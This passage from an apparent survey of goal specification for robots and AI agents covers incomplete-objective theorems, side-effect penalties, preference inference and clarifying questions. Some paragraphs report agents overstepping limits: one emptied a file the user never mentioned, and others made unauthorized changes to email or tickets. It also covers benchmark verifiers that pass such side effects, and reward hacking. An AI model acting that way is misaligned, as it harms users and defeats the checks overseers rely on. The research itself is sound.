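Policy A's score for pushing the cylinder and opening the drawer is the lowest in the table. In five of its nine failures, the conditions in the goal were true and the attempt ended, but the benchmark's own test rejected the result. Hamm calls this a measurement artefact. The sentence may have been less precise than the test, because it only specifies a quarter of the table for the cylinder, while the benchmark measures the cylinder's distance from a target point. Counting those five attempts as successes would raise policy A's average from 58% to 68%.

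To test whether sentences do badly because they leave facts out, Hamm gave other policies the same facts as a list of 1s and 0s. With one goal for the whole task, policies averaged 48% with sentences, 35% with the list and 73% with encoded images, so the facts were more useful as sentences than as a list. A third format gave each object's rough position, which the sentences don't, but averaged only 37%, so more geometric detail doesn't help by itself. This comparison may understate all three formats, because the policies reused a network trained on images, and sentence policies trained from scratch did as well or better.

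Given a picture of a goal in these scenes, CLIP picked out the right description no more often than chance. The policies could still use the sentences because they learned what the encodings meant for control. But a system that chose its target by CLIP score in this environment might do little better than choosing at random. Cachet and colleagues had better results with newer, larger models and whole-body poses. Training CLIP further on the simulated scenes raised its accuracy at finding the right sentence in a large batch from 1–2% to 14%, but the best policy using the improved version succeeded only 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the best policy using the original.

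Hamm also compared 324 ways of wording the goals. Stating what was not the case, such as "the block is not in the drawer", did the most harm, because the same phrases appeared in almost every goal and made the encodings more alike. The comparison tested only the encodings, without a robot, but it suggests that listing things to avoid could make a user's main request harder for such a system to recognise.

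Breaking a task into steps raised the success rate of policies given sentences from 48% with one sentence to about 57% with one per step, but lowered that of policies given encoded images from 73% to 54%. Most of the drop came from pushing the cylinder and then opening the drawer, where success fell from 95% to 15% even though each step was easy on its own. Hamm found that completing the push left the arm in a state from which the policy couldn't open the drawer, much as the simulated car reached its second goal facing the wrong way.

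### Instructions with generated pictures

Recent robot policies often accept several kinds of goal at once. *π0.7* (2026) presents a general-purpose robot policy that can take a short instruction for the current step together with pictures of how the scene should look soon. A separate image generator produces these pictures from the instruction and the robot's current view. The generator is built on BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that can understand, generate and edit images, and its further training included web data and videos of people.

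This is the two-stage design again, with a picture as the target. It avoids two of the problems with photographs described earlier, because nobody has to do the task first to take the picture, and the generator can keep the current lighting and leave the newspaper where it is. Cachet and colleagues had considered generated images in 2024 and decided against them. Even the best image editors then had trouble matching both the environment and the instruction, and one picture took at least 20 seconds.

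According to *π0.7*, a generated picture can often make the objective clearer to the policy than words can, so the robot follows instructions better. But the picture may not show what the user meant. For the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", the generator has to draw the cup in a particular spot, and its choice probably reflects where cups stood in its training images. The user could reject a wrong picture, but a long task needs many pictures, and few people would want to check them all.

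Another way to narrow a sentence is to add locations. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) argues that ordinary task labels are too formulaic and imprecise to control a robot well. It therefore trains policies on several kinds of prompts, including sentences with image coordinates for a mushroom to pick up and the plate to put it on. Another model is meant to reason about the task and issue these commands. The coordinates identify the plate, but someone or something still has to choose the point where the mushroom should go.

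*WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) combines more formats, using training data that link detailed captions, goal images and video demonstrations to the same scene changes and robot actions. The paper's rationale is that a coarse instruction can't specify object states, styles of movement or intermediate goals. A video can show how to pour slowly, which GRIF's image pairs could not.

### When the scene gives the task away

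A robot that scores well on a benchmark with written instructions may not be using them to select its goal. LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which researchers test many of these policies, has four suites of ten tasks. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, examined the task files to find what information a policy needs from the instruction in each suite. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the number of tasks for which a policy could pick the right goal without reading the instruction, if it recognised each scene and had memorised one task for it.

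| Suite | Scenes | What the sentence has to supply | Right goal without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | The goal itself | 1 in 10 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate | About half, by guessing |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which object to put in the basket | Up to 10 in 10 |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | Very little | 9 in 10 |

A high score on LIBERO-Long is good evidence that a robot can carry out a long sequence of movements, because the suite has the longest tasks and most of its goals have several parts. But it doesn't show much about whether the robot follows instructions, since a policy that never read them could still attempt the right task nine times out of ten. LIBERO-Object may have the same problem. Trinh and colleagues say the sentence specifies the object there, but each scene has only one task, so a policy that can tell the scenes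 apart might learn the object from the scene. LIBERO-Goal is the only suite in which the sentence alone determines what to do.

GRIF's encoders had relied on the same shortcut in training by matching instructions to kitchens. In both cases, the remedy is to keep the scene fixed and change the sentence. LIBERO-Goal does this with ten goals in one scene, and Myers and colleagues did it with 15 instructions across three scenes.

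## What happens to the features a goal does not mention

Most goals, whether given as coordinates, images or sentences, leave out something the user cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps improving on an objective with such omissions will eventually make the user worse off than before, by an unlimited amount. Only part of this result carries over to goals, because the proof assumes the objective is a quantity to maximise, whereas a goal is a condition to meet.

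Their model describes the world by L attributes, such as the quality of a service or the tidiness of a room. The user's utility U rises with each attribute. The model represents limited resources by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Once the agent has used up its resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ.

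The agent's objective includes only J of the L attributes and increases with each of them. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually brings the objective as close as possible to its highest attainable value. The model doesn't specify how the agent does this, so the results hold for any method of optimization.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an unnamed attribute is still above its minimum in that state. The agent could lower it slightly and put the freed resources into a named attribute. This would raise the objective, so the state was not final. The agent lowers the unnamed attribute only because it can use the resources elsewhere.

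### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that chooses content for a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. But well-being is very hard to measure and revenue is easy, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective.

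Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being. If it treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
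| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the system starts with more diversity and well-being than is ideal. After the second row, each further gain in the objective lowers the designers' utility. If they monitored only the objective, they would see steady improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report the same pattern for their own version, in which every choice of two attributes eventually left utility below its starting level.

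Naming more attributes reduces the loss. The final utility is 10 with one named attribute, 14.1 with two and 17.3 with three, all below the starting value of 18.8. Whether utility falls also depends on the starting point. If the system had started with no revenue or engagement and 5 of each other attribute, the two-attribute objective would have raised utility from 10 to 14.1.

### When the loss has no limit

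Theorem 2 gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Here, this means that the set includes its boundary and that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Under this condition, any incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an unnamed attribute can fall far enough.

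The proof uses the same exchange of resources. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest objective value among them. From that state, the agent can lower an unnamed attribute to raise a named one, which gives a higher objective value than any state worth at least u. An agent that keeps increasing the objective value eventually passes that maximum, and its state is then worth less than u.

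Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete objective that an agent can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to at least u.

To see why the condition matters, suppose two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 10, and the objective names only x. If utility is x + y, the agent can exchange y for x forever while utility stays at 10. The states with utility of at least 10 form an unbounded line, so the set is not compact.

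Now suppose that utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so that each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The best state has 5 of each and a utility of −0.01. The agent ends with a utility of −1 if y can fall to 0, −148 if y can fall to −5, and about −22,000 if y can fall to −10. The loss is unlimited only if the unnamed attribute can fall without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommendation system as a case of Theorem 2. The example shows how an agent reduces attributes its goal does not mention, but it does not show how utility can fall without limit, even if attributes can be negative. The resource formula squares the attributes, so a diversity of −3 uses as many resources as a diversity of 3, and the agent gains nothing by lowering diversity below 0.

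### Do the theorems apply to goals?

The proofs require an objective that always rises when a named attribute does. A goal predicate stays at 1 throughout the goal set, so once the agent is in that set, moving resources from unnamed attributes to named ones doesn't increase the objective. Suppose the recommendation system's goal is to reach at least 5 for both revenue and engagement. It can move from the starting state to 5 for all four attributes, which gives a utility of 20, and stop there. A stricter goal is closer to maximization. If the goal requires 7 for both, the remaining resources allow at most 1 each for diversity and well-being, and utility can't exceed 16.

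The goal of 5 for both also accepts a state with no diversity or well-being, worth only 10. The agent will choose that state if it is quicker to reach, as the shelf robot chose the broken vase. If both states are equally quick to reach, details of training determine which one it chooses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, and that incompleteness alone doesn't make a specification unsafe.

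Recent tests of language models that operate software include examples of both mechanisms. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that appends a second file to a first and renumbers the lines. The user wants to be able to run the script repeatedly without adding the same content twice. One agent achieved this with a single short command that empties the second file after the merge. The user never asked to change that file, and the test checks only the first.

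Four leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95% of the 150 tasks in this benchmark, but only 37% without causing the harm that each task tests for. Chen and colleagues reworded each task up to five times and kept it only if a weaker agent caused harm while completing it, so these figures don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) gives an example of a tie, in a task where an agent requests money from coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. A correct run sends three requests. Abrich sent the last one twice to the same coworker, and the benchmark's tests passed both runs. Three published reinforcement learning methods train on this task and would give both runs the full reward, so training would neither encourage nor correct the duplicate.

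A frame condition is the requirement that nothing else should change. Abrich found that the tests in two benchmarks enforce it unreliably. When it checked the form once after submission, one of them passed all 36 runs in which the agent filled in the form correctly but also changed a field that nobody had mentioned. Neither benchmark wrongly passed a run with missing or incorrect work. Abrich had read the tests' code before designing the errors, so this contrast partly reflects where he looked. Adding a line that counts the payment requests was enough to reject the duplicates.

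Agents may also do more than the goal requires. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made a change that the user had not authorized. Most of these came from ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything. On the other tasks, the figure was 4.1%. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent errs if it also comments on the company's internal ticket. The comment takes extra work, so a preference for speed can't explain this error.

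### Agents that are never quite finished

A goal limits the damage only if the agent stops once it has succeeded. An agent that maximizes its probability of success may always be able to increase it further. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a freezer cold, and the household has 10 units of electricity in reserve. If the agent sets aside x units for the freezer, the probability of failure is e⁻ˣ. Setting aside 5 units gives a 99.3% chance of success, and setting aside all 10 gives 99.995%. The agent therefore sets aside all 10, even though the household would rather use some of the electricity for lights. The probability of success can never exceed 1, but it rises with every unit, so Theorem 1 covers this kind of objective.

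Discounting limits excessive preparation when preparing delays success. One more step of preparation multiplies the return by γ, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of success by a factor of more than 1/γ. Once the probability reaches γ, no further preparation can do that. An agent with γ = 0.95 stops preparing at 95% or earlier, while one with γ = 0.999 may continue up to 99.9%. Heavier discounting reduces excessive preparation but also makes the agent more willing to take a risky shortcut. If the agent earns a reward for every step it spends in the goal set, as it might with the freezer, it can keep adding safeguards after it succeeds, and discounting no longer gives it a reason to stop.

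Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a broader argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study fixed objectives that depend only on the outcome, including those in which some outcomes tie. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

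They assume a setting where competently pursuing an arbitrary objective turns out much worse than acting at random. This may be true of an agent that manages an energy grid, one of their examples, but a robot arm that can only rearrange three blocks has no catastrophic options. They also assume that the agent breaks ties by a fixed ordering of outcomes that does not depend on the designer's preferences. An agent that chose the smallest change among equally rewarded outcomes might avoid much of the harm.

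### Changing the objective along the way

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to let the user update the objective. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is how much utility the user gains per unit of resources spent on it. In the recommendation example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), which at the start is 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being. The paper's Theorem 3 shows that if the objective includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small change that efficiently raises the objective also raises utility. Revenue and engagement were therefore the right attributes to include at the start. Once every attribute is at 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the guarantee no longer holds, so the designers should stop the system there.

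This remedy assumes that the agent is efficient, lowering unnamed attributes only as far as it needs to in order to raise named ones. Without this assumption, the agent might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The remedy also assumes that the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the user checks, since a vase can break between two checks, and that the agent does not interfere with the updates.

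The objective can name only a few attributes at a time, but the user still has to know which ones matter most at the moment. This suits designers who understand the whole problem but can't write it all down. It doesn't help a user who never thought of an attribute that matters.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a practical form of updating, which corrects a faulty reward function by learning from people's preferences. The test environments include simulations of pandemic control and glucose monitoring, where the researchers know the true reward and can measure how much the agent earns. With a standard method of learning from preferences, the agent did relatively poorly and training was less stable, so the researchers had to add two terms to the training objective to restrain the corrections.

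### Penalties for side effects

Another remedy is to stop the agent from affecting what its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if every unnamed attribute stays constant, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is an equal gain in utility. But holding those attributes constant can also prevent useful trade-offs between attributes. In the recommendation example, the system starts with almost no spare resources, so with diversity and well-being held at 6.4, it can raise utility by less than 0.02, although the best state is 1.2 better.

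Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine the two remedies. At each update the user names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent keeps the others constant. In the example, the user might first name revenue and diversity, which the agent brings to 5 each, for a utility of 19.4. The user then names engagement and well-being, and utility reaches 20. They prove that this process leads to the best possible state, but the result needs the assumptions of both remedies.

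Keeping unnamed attributes constant requires a list of them, which a designer rarely has. Side-effect penalties use a general measure of change instead. Attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a collection of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its reward as

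R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

where R is the reward for the task and a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return that the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the gridworld, the shorter route pushes a box into a corner for good and earns 45 points, while the longer route earns 43. Suppose the agent has two auxiliary goals, reaching the door and putting the box back, worth 0.8 and 0.6 if it does nothing. The shorter route leaves them worth 0.8 and 0, so the penalty is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, times λ. The longer route leaves them worth 0.8 and 0.5, so the penalty is about 0.07 times λ. If the penalty applies once, the agent takes the longer route only if λ is more than about 5.6. A very large λ would stop it from moving the box at all.

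The designer doesn't have to know in advance that the user cares about the box. The method assumes that an action which greatly changes the agent's ability to achieve many auxiliary goals probably affects the user's real interests too. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. For example, it would penalize an agent for picking up a key that lets it open more doors.

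Overman and Bayati list three limitations. The designer has to calculate the best attainable return for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. Their own method replaces the returns with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, and raises λ after each observed violation. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, it kept violations close to the rate the user had chosen, but it can't respond to a violation that nobody detects.

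### What the starting state reveals

A penalty on change also penalizes changes that the user would welcome. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones by looking at how people had arranged the world before the robot arrived. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a room that people can cross by a paved path or over a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people must have avoided walking on it, so the robot should avoid it too.

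The strength of this evidence depends on what would have happened if the residents didn't mind dirtying the carpet. Suppose they have crossed the room five times, and that people who don't mind walk over the carpet half the time. Such people would have had a 1 in 32 chance of leaving it clean. If the robot starts with even odds on whether the residents mind, a clean carpet raises the probability that they do to 97%. This calculation accounts for how easily the carpet could have been dirtied, whereas DisCo RL gave a large weight to any variable that barely changed across the user's examples, whether or not it could easily have changed.

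Shah and colleagues' algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), works as follows:

1. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived, usually choosing actions that were good by her own reward function.
2. For each candidate reward function θ, it calculates p(s₀ | θ), the probability that Alice would have left the world in its present state s₀. This means adding up the probabilities of all the histories that end in s₀.
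3. It searches for the θ that best explains s₀, while favouring moderate values.
4. It adds this reward to the one that Alice specified for the task, multiplied by a weight λ, and the robot plans with the sum.

The researchers compared RLSP with two penalties in small gridworlds. One penalizes any change from the starting state's features. The other, relative reachability, penalizes the robot for making states harder to reach than they would be if it had done nothing. The table shows whether each method led to the behaviour Alice wanted.

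| Situation | Specified reward only | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fragile toy train that moves by itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick, with no task specified | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions it | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
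| Train needs a battery, reward omits it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from the route Alice took | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second row, the robot penalized for any difference broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery tasks, both penalties count using up a battery as a side effect. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, because at the start one battery is already gone and the train is still running.

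RLSP failed in the last row because Alice would not have broken that vase whether or not she cared about it, so finding it intact is no evidence that she cared. RLSP succeeded when the researchers withheld Alice's starting position, because it then had to consider histories in which she started elsewhere and could have broken the vase on her way.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The robot knows exactly how the world responds to actions, the programmers choose the features by hand, and the worlds are small enough to list every state. The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of T. If it assumes that Alice acted for only a step or two, it can infer little. If it overestimates T, it still learns what to avoid but may conclude that she doesn't care much about apples because she picked only two. And it can't learn about good conditions that people did nothing to bring about. Shah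 and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

The inferred preferences can also conflict with the task, because a task requires some change and the preferences usually favour leaving things as they are. RLSP settles such conflicts with the weight λ, which the researchers tuned for their tests. They suggest that a robot could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants.

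## Finding out which acceptable outcome the user prefers

The state of a room before the robot arrives and the owner's choice of words are both evidence of what the owner wants. Someone who wants a striped cup and can see a plain one beside it will usually mention the stripes, so if they just say "the cup", they more likely mean the plain one. If this evidence isn't enough, the robot can ask.

### Which blue block?

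*Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) studies instructions that name an object by a feature another object shares. A simulated arm faces three blocks: one plain red, one plain blue and one striped blue. Each of the three goals is to put two particular blocks close together. An instruction can name only one feature of each block, so "put red next to blue" fits two goals. Only one of them is the goal of the teacher, a program that stands in for the user.

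The learner infers the goal with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | goal) × P(goal)

The first factor on the right is how often a teacher with that goal would choose that instruction. Suppose all three goals are equally likely beforehand, and the teacher picks at random among the instructions that fit. Eight instructions fit the goal of pairing red with striped blue, so the teacher would say "put red next to blue" one time in eight. Only seven fit the goal of pairing red with plain blue, because "plain next to plain" is the same in either order. The weights are 1/8 and 1/7, so there is a 47% chance that the teacher means the striped block and a 53% chance that they mean the plain one.

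A pedagogical teacher avoids this by giving only instructions that fit a single goal. For the striped block, it says "put red next to striped", so the learner can be certain of the goal.

A pragmatic learner instead adapts to the way its teacher talks. Suppose it has found that a teacher who wants the striped block calls it "striped" nine times in ten and "blue" once, while a teacher who wants the plain blue block says "blue" half of the time. On hearing "blue", the learner compares 0.1 with 0.5 and concludes that there is an 83% chance the teacher means the plain block, since a teacher who wanted the striped one would probably have mentioned stripes. But this depends on having an accurate model of the teacher. If a new teacher calls every block by its colour, "blue" doesn't favour either block, and the learner should put the chance at 50% instead of 83%.

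In the experiment, the learner finds out how its teacher talks by checking its guesses:

1. The teacher gives an instruction, and the learner infers a goal.
2. The learner restates that goal in an instruction of its own.
3. The teacher infers a goal from the restatement and reports whether it matches the original.
4. If it matches, the arm attempts the goal and learns from the attempt. If not, the teacher tries another instruction.
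5. After a mismatch, a pragmatic learner lowers its probability of using that restatement for that goal by 0.1 and rescales the rest. A probability of 1/7, or 14%, falls to about 5%. A literal learner changes nothing.

A random teacher paired with a literal learner did worst. Pedagogy and pragmatism each helped, and the two together did best. Literal learners made communication errors at a steady rate throughout training. Pragmatic learners made fewer as training went on, and eventually made none if the teacher was pedagogical. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tried teachers who favoured one kind of feature, such as colour. The pragmatic learner adapted to them and did almost as well as the best pairing.

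A learner that checks its guess by restating it can still miss a mistake. Suppose the teacher wants the striped block and the learner has wrongly settled on the plain blue one. If the learner restates its goal as "put blue next to red", the teacher may take those words to mean its own goal and confirm them. With a random teacher and an untrained learner, both drawing their guesses in proportion to the probabilities above, about 22% of such wrong guesses would pass the check.

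The teacher and the learner in this experiment are both programs, and there are only three goals. A pedagogical teacher has to know every goal the learner might consider, but a person may not have noticed the second blue block.

### Letting a language model choose what matters

Most requests don't come with a short list of possible meanings. "Bring me a fruit" could apply to any scene with fruit in it, and a robot that has only practised with tomatoes has to work out which other objects count. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, gave this job to a language model, GPT-4. Their method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), has three steps:

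1. The program turns the camera image into a list of objects and their properties.
2. GPT-4 answers yes or no to whether each kind of object and each colour matters for the instruction.
3. The program makes a pixel mask that marks only the relevant objects.

The policy learns from demonstrations to act on the mask. It never receives the instruction, so the mask has to contain all the goal information the policy needs.

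In simulation, policies trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than policies that learned from the full image and the instruction. In a study with 18 people, checking GPT-4's list of relevant features took significantly less time than choosing them by hand from 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, and the resulting policies were about equally good. The researchers also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After one demonstration of throwing away a soda can, the robot could also throw away a water bottle. Most of its failures came from the software that labelled the objects.

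One test with ambiguous requests used a policy trained on scenes with either a tomato or an apple, then showed it scenes with both. LGA handled "bring me a fruit", an instruction absent from training, better than ordinary imitation did. But this shows only that the robot can tell what a fruit is. Both objects are fruits, so a user who wanted the apple could get the tomato.

The mask also makes omissions more serious. If GPT-4 doesn't list a vase as relevant to fetching fruit, the program deletes the vase from the policy's view, so the policy can't avoid it, even if the demonstrator always did. Peng and colleagues tested a more cautious version that keeps the original image along with the mask.

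### A detour around a drill

A demonstration can show a preference that the instruction left out. Suppose a user steers a robot to a bin twice, each time with the instruction "throw away the can". On one trip they steer it straight across a shirt on the floor, but on the other they go around a drill. The instruction is the same, so something the user didn't mention must explain the detour.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, extended LGA to use this kind of evidence:

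1. The program looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the movements differ by more than a set amount although LGA produces the same mask for both.
2. It gives GPT-4 the instruction, the objects the two scenes share and the objects that differ, and states that the user behaved differently.
3. GPT-4 lists preferences that could explain the change, such as "avoid electronics", with probabilities that add up to 1.
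4. If one preference stands out, the program adopts it. If not, it asks the user to describe the preference in words.
5. GPT-4 chooses the relevant features again, this time with the preference as well as the instruction.

The program asks the user a question when the entropy of these probabilities is above 1 bit. Probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% have an entropy of 0.75 bits, and four explanations at 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits. Sun and colleagues also used entropy to pick clear photographs.

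Spot learned from demonstrations with a drill to avoid a laptop, which was not in any demonstration, and from demonstrations with a shirt to walk across a pair of trousers. The generalization is impressive, but it comes from GPT-4's assumptions about what people usually prefer. "Avoid electronics", "avoid hard objects" and "avoid anything expensive" all explain the detour around the drill equally well. The laptop test could not distinguish between these rules because all three predict that the robot should avoid it. A glass vase could help, since it is hard but not electronic.

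In nine simulated scenarios with common preferences, such as keeping away from hot objects, the extended method tended to do better than LGA, and the difference was significant in four. Each policy had only five test states per scenario, so the other comparisons are inconclusive.

Twelve people then took part in a study of more personal preferences, such as a favourite food or the dish they would put it on. They found that describing a preference in a sentence took much less effort and was less frustrating than editing a list of features. Policies trained on their sentences performed significantly better than those from LGA alone. Success was measured against the feature lists the same people had written, so a policy scored well if GPT-4 produced roughly the same list from the sentence.

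The study provides less evidence on whether the system asks at the right moments. Peng and colleagues confirmed that entropy was higher for the personal preferences than for the common ones, but they chose the threshold of 1 after seeing those values and did not report how often it would be wrong on new tasks.

The method also needs a contrast between demonstrations. If the drill was never in the user's way, no pair of demonstrations would show that they mind it. The program uses only the fact that the movement changed, not how it changed, so it can't distinguish a user who keeps far away from the drill from one who steps over it.

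### Asking just often enough

A robot could decide whether to ask the user based on the error rate its owner will accept. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that does this with conformal prediction. This statistical method turns a model's probabilities into a list of options with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. In one test, the robot is asked to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

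The system needs some preparation:

1. People collect 400 example situations and mark the right option in each.
2. In every example, a language model gives a probability to each of five options. Four are plans it has written itself, and the fifth is "an option not listed here".
3. The program records a score for each example, which is 1 minus the probability of the right option.
4. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε, such as 15%. The program sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (400 + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is position 341.

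Suppose that score is 0.80. In a new situation, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, it keeps both and the robot asks which to use. If the plastic bowl gets 0.95, it is the only option left and the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions among theirs, so it falls within the first 341 at least 85% of the time. Whenever it does, the right option is on the list. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples collected.

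This works even if the language model is poor. A worse model gives the right option lower probabilities, which lengthens the lists and leads to more questions. In the kitchen task below, switching from Google's PaLM 2 to the weaker GPT-3.5 left the share of right plans at 87% but raised the share of tasks with a question from 67% to 86%.

The researchers tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes or handled objects in an office kitchen. The acceptable error rate was 25% for sorting and 15% in the kitchen.

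| Task and method | Right plan (%) | Task completed (%) | Attempts with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, never asks | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |

In the kitchen tasks, the robot that never asked for help chose a wrong plan 38% of the time. KnowNo reduced this to 13% but asked a person for help in two thirds of the tasks. That is about 2.7 questions for each additional correct plan, because many questions only confirm what the robot would have done anyway. A simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, chose the correct plan equally often but asked for help in 81% of the tasks.

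The guarantee holds only if the new situations resemble the examples, the language model receives a correct description of the objects, the robot can carry out the plan, and the person answers truthfully. It also covers only the average error rate, so a system with an overall error rate of 15% could be wrong every time in some rare kind of situation.

The definition of success also matters when the user prefers one acceptable outcome to another. If several options are acceptable, the list has to include at least one of them. Ren and colleagues give the example of a request for a soda when both Coke and Sprite are on the table. If the list contains only Sprite, the robot brings Sprite without asking, which counts as a success even if the user much prefers Coke.

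### Coding agents with half a request

The most detailed measurements of when agents ask questions now come from software. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 bug reports by removing details such as error messages. They then gave coding agents either the full report or the short one, with the option of questioning a simulated user who had the full report.

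The table shows how often the agents failed to ask about a short report and how often they asked about a full one. The researchers looked only at the first three turns, because agents that had not asked by then rarely did so later.

| Model | "You may ask": missed (%) | "You may ask": unneeded (%) | "Asking is critical": missed (%) | "Asking is critical": unneeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
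| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds when the prompt stressed asking questions. Sonnet 3.5 and Llama mostly made fewer of one kind and more of the other, as one would expect if a prompt changes an agent's general willingness to ask more than its ability to notice missing information. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are out of date, but the two kinds of error are still the right things to measure.

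When the researchers required agents to ask questions, success on the short reports rose by up to 74% compared with agents that couldn't ask. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. It asked roughly four questions per task, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, and took 75 steps on average instead of 65. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, whereas Deepseek often asked about technical details that a person reporting a fault wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses the same two criteria for a good question: the answer should affect success, and the user should be able to give it.

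One test suggests that current models ask useful questions but stop too early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from Upwork jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request, questions a simulated client until it chooses to stop, and then writes the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software meets every tested requirement. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks.

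The researchers varied the conditions for two of the cheaper models:

| What the agent could find out | GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed (%) | GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the client | 6 | 5 |
| Answers before coding | 49 | 39 |
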